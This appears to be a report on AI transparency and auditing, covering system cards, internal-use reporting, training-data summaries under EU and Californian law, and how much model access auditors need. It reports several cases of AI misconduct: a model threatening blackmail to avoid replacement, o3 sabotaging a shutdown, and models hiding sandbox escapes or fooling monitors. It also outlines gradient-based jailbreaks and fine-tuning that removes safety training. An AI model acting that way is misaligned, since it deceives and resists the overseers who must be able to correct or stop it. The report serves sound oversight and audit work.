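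Secrecy protects the questions but makes the result harder to check. Wan and colleagues count an evaluation as reproducible only if the developer publishes its code and prompts. By that standard, outsiders cannot reproduce a biology test with secret questions. A developer could publish a few harmless sample questions and a digital fingerprint of the full set, and show the full set to an auditor. The auditor could later use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had swapped the questions. Someone would still have to write new questions regularly, because anyone who sees the old ones might leak them.

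### Transcripts and safeguard failures

Transcripts show differences that don't appear in a score. Two models might each leave the sandbox in 3% of scenarios, one because it misunderstood an instruction and the other because it looked for a way out and then concealed what it had done. An auditor would worry much more about the second. Transcripts can also show that an automatic grader marked a useful but oddly worded answer as a failure.

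Published transcripts contain dangerous details, and later models could learn from them what a test looks like. Publishing only short excerpts avoids most of this risk, but the developer may choose flattering ones. An auditor who has read the full set can say whether the excerpts are typical.

Who should know about safeguard failures changes most with time, because the release rule usually favours telling more people about a known weakness once the developer has repaired it.

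### What system cards contain

Anthropic's cards for its Mythos models include many biology scores and some unflattering findings. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes the November card. Teams used Mythos 5.2 on scientific projects, including one on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the card describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating how new an idea was.

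In these results, the model saved experts a lot of time but didn't help them produce a plan that graders thought would work. The participants were guessing what they could have done without the model, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with people who worked without it. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, its second threshold for biological risk. thezvi agrees with that decision but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have changed it. If Anthropic named that score before testing, readers could see whether it had followed its own rule.

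In cybersecurity, Anthropic published scores for finding flaws and for the sandbox test, and named METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Frontier Design as outside testers. It said that Fable 5.2 blocks about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 and that its safeguards are just as robust. Customers will notice if the model refuses them less often, but they can't check whether the safeguards are as robust. Anthropic also relayed a security firm's finding that every other leading model it tested missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. It didn't name the firm, so readers can't ask how the firm ran the comparison.

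These figures are hard to compare with those of other developers. Charnock and colleagues cite 2026 cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that report scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two public tests of research and programming skill. Readers can use these scores to compare, somewhat, how well models can do AI research. But the test of 1,829 software flaws is Anthropic's own, so readers learn little by comparing its score of 89.6% with a competitor's result on a different test. Wan and colleagues found that developers also often describe abilities, risks and safeguards in different terms. When they scored Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, both released in 2025, Anthropic disclosed nearly everything that OpenAI did and more. The exceptions were OpenAI's rewards for people who report flaws in its AI and its policy on keeping and deleting data.

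Cards can also be too long for readers to get through. Anthropic's June card ran to 319 pages, and thezvi, who has read many such documents, admits in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* to skipping parts of it. Much of the text barely changes from one card to the next, so a list of changes at the front would help readers more than adding pages would.

Running more tests doesn't help once models get nearly everything right. In July, thezvi objected in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's autonomy tests had reached that point, so the company was relying on judgement. Judgement may be the best evidence left, but the public can't check it, and an auditor would need to know who made it and what they considered.

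Developers should also state in the card when they have left something out. The Transparency Index already gives a company credit for stating that it lacks some information, if the company names whoever has it, and usually gives credit when a contract forbids disclosure and the company makes that clear. Similarly, a developer could write that it is withholding the prompts that got past a safeguard until the repair is finished, and that the UK institute has a copy. Readers would still not see the prompts, but they would know that a failure had occurred and whom to ask about it.

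### Models at work inside the company

Companies publish a system card when they release a model, so system cards can easily miss models used only internally. Charnock and colleagues propose a separate report on internal use. It would cover any model that does "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the developer's research or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data or testing other models. Earlier papers counted only models that outsiders couldn't use. Charnock and colleagues also include public models, because a mistake in the next model's training code does the same damage whether or not the model that wrote it is public.

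They sort the information into four categories and suggest what developers could publish and what they should share in confidence.

| Category | Sample questions | Public summary | Confidential detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ in ability from public ones? What share of the company's internal computing do they use? | Scores on well-known tests, and broad trends in computing | Exact computing figures, and links to models not yet announced |
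| Usage | What tasks do they do? Do they work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? | General kinds of work, such as coding | Which parts of training they work on, and with how much autonomy |
| Safety mitigations | What protections are in place? Has anyone tested whether a model can fool its monitors? | Training methods that shape behaviour, and an outline of the safeguards | Designs of monitors, and weaknesses found in tests |
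| Governance | Which uses are forbidden? Who has access? | Main rules, and how staff can raise concerns | Which employees have access, and details of audits |

Each category addresses a different concern. Reporting a jump in capabilities would warn outsiders about a more dangerous model before anyone can buy it. Information on usage and mitigations shows how far an error could spread and what might stop it. Governance information could reveal that a handful of people control a very powerful system, and it can also show how carefully a company introduces a new model. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that it spent 24 hours testing Claude Mythos Preview for misaligned behaviour before wide internal use.

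Charnock and colleagues recognise that developers may not answer every question at once, and recommend starting with four:

1. Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and how will it respond to them?
2. How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
3. What safety measures apply to internal models?
4. What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

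The answer to the last question can go to several recipients in different levels of detail. Suppose experts review 70% of the changes and an AI model checks the other 30%. The company could tell the public that people review most changes. It could give a regulator the percentage and its trend, since a fall from 90% to 70% in six months would suggest that the company was handing over control quickly. An auditor could examine a sample of the reviewed changes to check whether the experts are reading them, since an expert who approves 400 changes a day probably isn't.

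The proposal calls for a new report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Most reports could be short. If a model's abilities and tasks had stayed much the same, the developer could largely confirm its last report. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the work to come at the start, when the developer has to list its internal models. They note that state and EU laws already require developers to report some of this. They also warn that having to report every significant change could tempt a busy developer to rush.

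A report is only the developer's account. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, since regulators could use a false statement against them later. But regulators can do this only if someone discovers that the statement was false, which is less likely for internal models because customers never use many of them. In May 2026, METR published the first assessment to cover the risks of internal use at several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

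The dispute over the November card shows why such checks matter. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed Autonomy Threat Model 2, its threshold for AI research. A few days earlier, according to thezvi, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. thezvi argues that Anthropic therefore had no basis for being confident in its decision. In Anthropic's defence, METR's estimate concerned a different internal model, though thezvi considers the two close in ability. Outsiders could debate this only because both Anthropic's decision and METR's estimate were public.

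### Could disclosure speed up a race?

Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish only a broad or rescaled figure for the computing power they move to automated AI research. This is meant to let outsiders follow the trend without learning the amounts, and to keep competitors from copying the move. If even that figure might worsen a race between developers, the developer should instead share the information with an auditor under a confidentiality agreement or with a regulator in a private report.

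They consider the remaining risk minimal because regulators and auditors could better oversee developers' safety practices. This is the weaker part of their answer, since an auditor who learns that two companies are racing can't necessarily slow them down. Confidential reporting deals with the worry more directly because competitors never see the number, but it deprives the public of one of the best early signs that AI research is becoming automated.

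Developers already publish similar signals when it suits them. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview had made its staff four times as productive on average, which probably interests a competitor at least as much as a rough computing figure. Secrecy could even encourage a race if competitors overestimate what a developer is keeping secret. Charnock and colleagues say that disclosure could make competitors speed up, but they give no example of this happening. Until someone finds one, the worry justifies keeping exact computing figures confidential but is little reason to withhold information about safeguards, forbidden uses or human review.

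### Does publicity change what developers do?

Bommasani and colleagues expect public and verified information to start a "race to the top", because everyone could see which company had fallen behind on safety. Charnock and colleagues also think developers may want to be seen as the best in their class. But they point out that disclosure could have the opposite effect if a company uses a competitor's weaker practices to argue that its own are good enough.

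The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the longest record on this question. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have published it three times since 2023, most recently in December 2025. They ask 100 questions about each company's main model and give one point for each adequate disclosure:

- 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, computing power and labour.
- 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards.
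- 36 concern its use and effects after release.

Seven companies submitted their own reports for the latest edition. The researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents. They used an AI agent to help, which found some facts they had missed but also some irrelevant ones. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

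| Group | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 15 |

IBM got 95, the highest score in the history of the index, while Midjourney and xAI got 14 each. The average was just under 41. Companies disclosed least about what went into their models, earning an average of 9.2 out of 34 points in that category. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each got three points or fewer there.

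The first two editions suggest publicity can lead companies to disclose more. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, and every company assessed in both years published something new. On average, companies disclosed new information on 16.6 questions, and some set up internal procedures for preparing their reports. But the researchers had also started asking companies to submit reports, which made disclosure easier, so part of the rise came from the change in method.

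The fall to 41 in 2025 is just as hard to interpret. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 questions, kept only nine unchanged and made several stricter. They also scored some companies for the first time. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) therefore advises caution about the drop. But new questions can't easily explain why Amazon lost only two points while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37. Some companies also stopped publishing information they had published before. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing and energy used in training, but it didn't do so in 2025.

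Participation also fell, from fourteen companies submitting reports in 2024 to seven in 2025. One company that declined said it wasn't an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The index scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large developers, and all five finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to earn a high one. If so, a public ranking discourages the worst secrecy but does little to make the biggest developers more open than that.

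The index measures disclosure, so a company could score well by publishing an honest account of poor safety. The AI Safety Index, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, grades safety practices more directly. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that no company got better than a C+ in the latest edition, and that the reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments. Making the commitments public didn't stop the companies from weakening them, but it let reviewers compare the new versions with the old, and customers and lawmakers can act on that comparison.

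### Transparency washing

Some scholars worry that companies and lawmakers will pursue disclosure instead of real improvement, a concern Bommasani and colleagues discuss as "transparency washing". They accept that publishing information about a harm doesn't compensate the people it injured or prevent the next one. But they argue that public information lets journalists, researchers, campaigners and officials jointly put pressure on a company, especially if someone has planned how to analyse the information and what decisions it should affect.

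The history of the tobacco industry shows how weak disclosure can fail. By the 1950s there was strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. The companies' own research confirmed the harm, but in public they promoted doubt. When the US government first regulated cigarettes in 1966, the companies lobbied for a single line on the packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", in place of stronger warnings. The label gave smokers a conclusion without the evidence behind it, much of which came out only through lawsuits. Those lawsuits ended in a 1998 settlement that cost the companies an estimated $200 billion or more over its first 25 years.

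A system card gives readers far more information than a cigarette packet did, but the developer still chooses the tests and writes the summary. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the tobacco case that an independent party has to verify companies' claims. A plan for using the information matters too. For example, a regulator might require an outside test within a month if a card shows that a model came close to a threshold for biological risk. Without such a plan, the company could publish the same finding every year and change nothing.

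### Frank developers and bad headlines

In May 2025 Anthropic published a 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model worked at a fictional company and read emails revealing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. The testers prompted it to consider the long-term consequences, and it often threatened to expose the affair unless the engineer let it keep running. In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, Goldman (2025) describes the headlines about scheming and blackmail that followed, and the online backlash. Some people pointed out that such results make users distrust both the model and Anthropic. Goldman suggests that other developers might decide to say less about their own models.

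This fear is reasonable, because a company that hadn't run such a test would have avoided the headline. But Goldman's examples of secrecy don't prove it. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late in March 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card in April on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. Both happened before the blackmail story, so it can't have caused them. The headlines didn't stop Anthropic from publishing either, since it released the 319-page card a year later.

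Developers that don't publish their evaluation results can still get bad publicity, because outsiders run their own tests. Days after OpenAI opened a website about its safety evaluations, Palisade Research, an outside group, announced that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow the shutdown. A developer that reports such behaviour first can at least explain how the test worked and what it has changed since.

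Goldman calls for more disclosure with better context. The blackmail result can't be understood without its context, because the scenario was fictional and the testers had designed it to force a choice between being shut down and using blackmail. A card could put those conditions in the same sentence as the finding, so that journalists who quote the finding are more likely to include the conditions. Some headlines would still be unfair. If every major developer had to run the same test and publish the result on the same day, news coverage would focus on how the models compared, and a developer would gain nothing by staying quiet.

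## Training data summaries

Developers disclose even less about their training data than about how they tested their models. One reason is that the data combines several kinds of sensitive information. A large scrape of the web includes people's addresses and details of their illnesses, along with copyrighted novels and news articles. The developer's choice of sources and the prices it paid are trade secrets. Some scientific papers in the data could help someone make a weapon, and a list of the papers a developer removed for that reason would help an attacker find them.

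Publishing a whole dataset could harm the people described in it, the copyright owners, the developer and people with no connection to it. The EU and California require developers to publish a summary instead.

### The EU template, field by field

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of any general-purpose AI model, including an open one, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. The summary must cover every stage of training, and a developer that trains its model further on new data must generally update it every six months. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had the power to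 enforce the duty with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office can also demand fuller technical documentation in confidence.

| Field | What the developer publishes | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Data types | A size band for text, images, audio and video, with the kinds of content, the languages and the latest collection date | Exact sizes and the mix of sources |
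| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset and a link, with a general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets |
| Licensed data | Whether it has deals with rights holders, and for which types of data | The other party, the works and the price |
| Other private datasets | Names that are already public, and a general description of the rest | Names that are not public |
| Web crawling | The crawlers' names and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | The other 90%, and individual pages |
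| User data | Whether it trained on chats or on data from its other services, and which services | How much data, and from how many users |
| Synthetic data (made by AI models) | The names of the models that made it, if they are on the market, and information about any others | The data and its quantity |
| Other sources | A description, for example of scanned paper documents | Titles |
| Processing | Its measures to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content | The details of its filters |

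The size bands are wide. For text, developers choose between fewer than 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Most frontier models probably fall in the top band, so the answer hardly distinguishes them.

A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public datasets of the same type that the developer used. If a developer trained on 20 trillion tokens from public text datasets, the threshold would be 600 billion tokens. A freely downloadable dataset of 200,000 pirated books, at 100,000 tokens each, would come to 20 billion tokens, or 0.1% of the total, so the developer wouldn't have to name it.

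The list of domain names also favours large rights holders. If a crawler gathered material from 5 million domains, the developer would list 500,000 of them, which would probably include every big newspaper but not a poet's own website. Small and medium-sized companies list only the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. Even a full list wouldn't identify individual works. If somebody had uploaded a novelist's book to a document-sharing site, the novelist would learn only that the developer had crawled that site.

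The Commission left out these details partly to protect trade secrets. It reasons that rights holders who signed a licence already know about it, so the public needs to know little more than that licences exist. A newspaper that negotiated a deal does know about it, but a freelance writer whose articles are in the newspaper's archive may not. Leaving out the exact proportions of code, books and web pages is easier to defend, because they are valuable to a competitor and an author can enforce a copyright without knowing them.

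For websites too small to make the list, the European Commission recommends that developers voluntarily tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain for training. The AI Office checks whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but not whether the developer used a particular work.

### What two frontier developers published

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model went on sale in the EU. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 dates from July. Each is a few pages long.

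| Reader | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rights holder | OpenAI used Common Crawl and its own crawler, GPTBot. It has "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives | Anthropic used Common Crawl and its own crawler, ClaudeBot. It has licensing deals and also used "acquired physical texts" |
| Privacy authority | OpenAI may train on people's use of ChatGPT and Codex, depending on their settings. Filters reduce personal information | Anthropic may train on chats if users allow it or send feedback, and on its employees' use of internal models |
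| Safety researcher | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 made some of the data, as did unnamed internal and outside models | Anthropic models that are not on the market made some of the data |

A rights holder can learn from the summaries which crawlers to block in future. OpenAI and Anthropic both say their crawlers follow the instructions that site owners leave in a file called robots.txt, though Anthropic adds "where appropriate". It is much harder to find out what the companies have already taken, because neither listed domain names. OpenAI named categories such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals", and Anthropic wrote that its sources included sites ending in .com, .org and .net. The field for domain information calls for a list, gives "example.com" as the format and suggests a downloadable file. The Commission's notice does give the companies a small excuse, because in places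 it describes this information as a summary "in a summarised narrative form".

Neither company said which releases of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, it used. That information would have filled part of this gap. Site owners can look up which of their pages are in each dated release, so a publisher could have found out which of its pages the companies might have trained on without seeing any of their data. It still wouldn't have known which pages they filtered out afterwards.

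OpenAI also says its crawling ran from roughly March 2013 to May 2026. The company was founded in December 2015 and does not explain the earlier start date. Either someone else collected the earliest pages or the dates refer to something other than collection.

A privacy authority could use Anthropic's answers to check whether the company's practice matches its settings page. OpenAI's answers are more confusing. It ticked "no" when asked whether it had trained on users' interactions with the model, and "yes" for its other services, which it said included ChatGPT. The "no" may mean that nobody had yet used Astra itself. But a ChatGPT user who read only that answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had not trained on ChatGPT conversations. Neither company said how many people's conversations it had used or how often its filters miss personal details.

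Safety researchers learn most from the synthetic data field. A fault in one model can pass to the next through the data it generates, and researchers can see from OpenAI's answer which released models to examine. From Anthropic's answer, they can confirm that models outsiders can't test helped shape a public one. But OpenAI described its filtering only as "for quality and safety", and Anthropic described only its removal of illegal content. The template requires no more than this. Most papers about dangerous viruses are legal, so a developer can complete every field without mentioning such papers.

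### Better summaries and missing ones

Smaller developers have done better. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has a method for grading summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) tests it on five early examples. An evaluator scores up to 242 items as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, with more weight on the important ones. The scores produce one grade for transparency, based on whether the information is clear and complete, and another for usefulness, based on whether readers can find and understand it.

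| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ | A+ |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

These grades come from the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, as it stood on 2 December 2026, and aren't legal verdicts. The evaluators count optional fields as mandatory, so a developer that did only what the law requires would lose marks. They also skip fields that don't apply, which helps companies with simple data. Bria, for instance, had little to explain beyond saying that it trained only on licensed material. For a photographer who never licensed anything to Bria or an agency, that statement is more useful than a long list of domains. A company that trains on much of the web can't make the same statement, but it could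 copy the Swiss team, which filled in every field and marked those that didn't apply.

The large developers were also slow. In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began. On 7 August the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, and that some, such as Mistral, hadn't given the names of their crawlers, which site owners need in order to block a crawler by name.

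The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Mondaq article reports that more than 30 companies received one because they had published no detailed summary and hadn't taken part in informal talks. By December the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries and judged, in a preliminary count, that 46 models still lacked one, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may not owe a separate summary for Sol if it is a modified version of GPT-5.6 Luna, which has one. The threat of fines seems to have produced many more summaries, but the low grades suggest that it has done less to improve their quality.

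### California's AB 2013 and the xAI case

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets covering twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). These include the data's sources, when the developer collected it, whether collection continues, and whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, as Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) reports.

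California asks about copyright and personal information more directly than the EU does. But almost any large scrape of the web contains both, so readers learn very little from a plain "yes". California's law also has no equivalent of the EU's 3% and 10% thresholds, which leaves more room to argue about how much detail is enough.

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, shortly before the law took effect. Its case rests on three parts of the US Constitution, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* sets out: the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. In essence, xAI objects that the state is forcing it to speak, taking valuable property without paying, and enforcing a law too vague to follow. It told the court that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection and "gut the AI industry", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026).

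On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). This was not a final ruling on whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026).

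Bonta replied in July that the disclosures are "classic commercial speech", meaning facts that help consumers choose between products (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). US courts usually give governments more freedom to require factual statements about a product than to require other speech. CAIDP, which supports the law, said in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that the court would likely issue its opinion before the end of 2026. The law remains in force during the appeal unless a court suspends it.

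CAIDP objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted work as its own secret. This is a fair complaint about the contents, but a selection of public material can itself be a trade secret if it took skill and money to assemble. The harder question for xAI is how much of that skill a high-level summary would reveal. xAI evidently found a level of detail it could accept, since it has published an EU summary for Grok 4.5. The AI Accountability Lab gave that summary a C for both transparency and usefulness.

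### What each side wants

Rights holders want to be paid and to have a say in who uses their work, as Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz describe in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026). They currently can't verify whether a developer respected their opt-outs. An author who suspects that a model was trained on her book usually needs evidence before she can sue, and the developer has it. Génération-NT's *Les géants de l'IA défient l'Europe en cachant leurs données d'entraînement* calls it almost impossible for an author to prove such use without this information. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) makes a broader case for disclosure, arguing that people need the information as citizens as well as consumers.

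Developers reply that finding good data is costly and is one of the few ways left to make a better model than a competitor's. Génération-NT reports that some also say they cannot trace every source, but it suspects that they mainly fear lawsuits. Both explanations could be true. A web scrape passes through many rounds of copying and filtering, and a developer that kept poor records in 2020 can't reconstruct them now. The Commission allows for this by letting developers of older models explain what they cannot recover. Developers have less excuse for being unable to trace pages that their own crawlers collected last year.

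A developer could also argue that disclosure is a security risk, because knowing which sites the developer relies on most would help someone corrupt a future model by planting false text online. That is a good reason not to publish how heavily the developer weights each site, but a weaker reason to withhold a list of half a million domains, because an attacker could learn little from it about where to start.

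### Searching the data instead of publishing it

Even a perfect summary would leave out most of what people want to know about their own work or data. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, adds that a description of a dataset doesn't reveal the practices and reasons behind it, such as why a developer kept one source and rejected another. To answer questions about particular material, the developer could search the dataset and share only the result.

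An author could check whether a developer trained on her novel by asking the developer to search its training data for 50 random passages from the book, each 20 words long. If the developer finds 46, the data almost certainly includes the whole book, and scanning errors could explain the missing four. If it finds two, they probably came from reviews that quoted her. The author learns this without seeing anyone else's work. She could also try to make the model recite her book, but failure wouldn't prove that the book was left out, because models can't repeat most of the text they were trained on.

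The Commission's voluntary check on request would work similarly for a single website. However, a competitor could piece together the whole list by submitting millions of domain names. The developer could prevent this by answering only people who prove they control the site, for instance by posting a code on it.

If a person wanted to know whether a developer's training data included information about her, a search for a common name would return results about thousands of strangers. She would have to supply more details, such as an old address or the exact words of a post. A privacy authority could submit these for her and make sure that the developer deletes them afterwards. EU law already gives people a right to ask companies for the data they hold about them, but an authority is better placed to dispute a developer's claim that the search is impossible.

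To check whether a test leaked into a model's training data, an auditor could search the data for the test's questions and report the share found. If the questions are secret, the developer shouldn't see them, so the search would need a structured transparency tool such as an enclave or encrypted matching. An exact search would miss translated or reworded questions, so the auditor could also write 200 new questions as difficult as 200 old ones and compare the model's scores on the two sets. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 9 percentage points, so a model that got 80% of the old questions right and 60% of the new ones had probably seen some of the old ones.

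A developer can truthfully say it filtered its training data for dangerous biology even if many hazardous documents remain. If a scrape contains a million such documents and the filter catches 99% of them, 10,000 are left. A government institute could search the data for its own list of worrying papers, but that list is itself dual-use information and should go to as few people as possible. The institute could also read a random sample of what the filter let through. Neither check would show what the model can do, since it might infer the missing steps from harmless textbooks, so the institute would still have to test the model with its safeguards off. The public needs to know only which broad subjects the developer filtered, who checked the result and whether the check found serious gaps.

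The reliability of all these searches depends on who runs them. A developer facing a lawsuit has a reason to search badly, and newspapers accuse OpenAI of misrepresenting how well it can search its own chat logs. An auditor could test the search by mixing in passages from documents that the developer has admitted using. If the search misses many of those, a "not found" result for somebody's novel is weak evidence that the developer didn't use it.

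In the EU, nobody is yet responsible for running such searches for the public. The European Commission refers rights holders to mediation and to national courts, which can order a company to disclose information about an infringement. But a court will usually want some evidence before ordering disclosure, and an author who can point only to a category such as "document-sharing sites" may not have enough.

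## How much auditors need to see

The access an auditor needs depends on the question. An auditor has to search the training data to find out whether it included a particular novel, but may never need to look at that data to find out whether a model lies. Yet developers and auditors often negotiate over how much access to grant, as if access were a single quantity.

### Levels of access

A language model processes a request in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations, and the final step gives a probability for each word that could come next. An auditor can look at the answer, the probabilities, the activations or the weights that produced them.

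| Level | What the auditor gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | The right to send prompts and read answers | Running test questions and trying to provoke bad answers |
| Output probabilities | How likely the model was to choose each word | Seeing how close the model came to a different answer |
| Internal activations | The numbers inside the model as it works | Looking for knowledge or intentions that the answer doesn't show |
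| Weights and fine-tuning (white-box) | The model itself, and the right to train it further | The strongest attacks, and a search for abilities that safety training has hidden |
| Documents, code and staff | Training records, source code, internal test results and interviews | Checking how the developer built the model and who decided what |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) calls the last row "outside-the-box" access and treats it as separate from the others. An auditor with a full copy of the weights still couldn't tell from them how the developer chose its data or why a manager overruled a worried employee.

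A compromise called de facto white-box access would let the auditor run any process on the model, including fine-tuning, but only through an interface to the developer's servers, so nobody outside the company would get a copy of the weights.

Access to the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, falls somewhere between access to queries and access to activations. Customers often see only a summary of it. The four developers that opened their internal models to METR also gave it the raw version for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

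### The early case against queries alone

While lobbying the EU over its AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Their 2024 paper was an early argument that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit.

Nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. An auditor with the weights can compute a gradient, which shows how small changes to a prompt would make a forbidden answer more likely, and use it to find a prompt that works. The result often looks like gibberish that no human tester would think to type. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, by developing them on open models, whose weights they had, and then trying them on the closed ones.

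An auditor who can only send queries also can't tell which part of a system produced a response. In the pathogen example, suppose the developer says it has repaired the safeguard, and the system now refuses the reworded request. The refusal could come from the model or from the classifier in front of it. If it comes only from the classifier, the next person to get past the classifier will receive the same biological information as before. An auditor who can switch the classifier off will find out in minutes whether the model itself refuses.

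When a model refuses a request, an auditor cannot easily tell whether it lacks the dangerous knowledge or has been trained not to reveal it. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can remove almost all of a model's safety training. An auditor who tries this learns what a thief could do with stolen weights, or what a customer could do if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

A model's activations can sometimes provide evidence that a fault is absent, which is hard to show from good answers alone, however many there are. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users by agreeing with their politics. If no program can detect from the activations whether a user has mentioned being conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to match the user's politics. They accept that the tools for reading activations are imperfect.

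The paper reviews techniques, so it can't show how much each extra level of access improves an audit as a whole. It also acknowledges that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, and that people wrote some of the best ones by hand.

### Three simulated audits

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure the difference by simulating three audits and varying three resources in each: access to the model's internals, the number of queries, and computing power. A small neural network called a probe stood in for the auditor, receiving whatever information the auditor would have had and producing the audit's conclusion. Computing power meant the size of the probe.

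In the first simulation, which was about fairness, the probe had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models to have gaps of different sizes. When the probe was fairly large, more queries cut its average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe cut the error by 2 to 10 points, and seeing inside the model cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

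An auditor can estimate a fairness gap without looking inside the model, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and the auditor only needs to collect enough outputs. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 50% from another. An auditor who submits 50 applications from each group will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, which is as large as the gap itself. With 5,000 from each group, the typical error falls to about 1 point.

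In the second simulation, when the auditor asked about one applicant, a dishonest developer sent back the model's genuine response to a similar applicant who had received the opposite decision. The probe had to tell these swapped responses from honest ones.

Goyal and colleagues scored this with AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen swapped response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe gets 1, and a probe that guesses gets 0.50.

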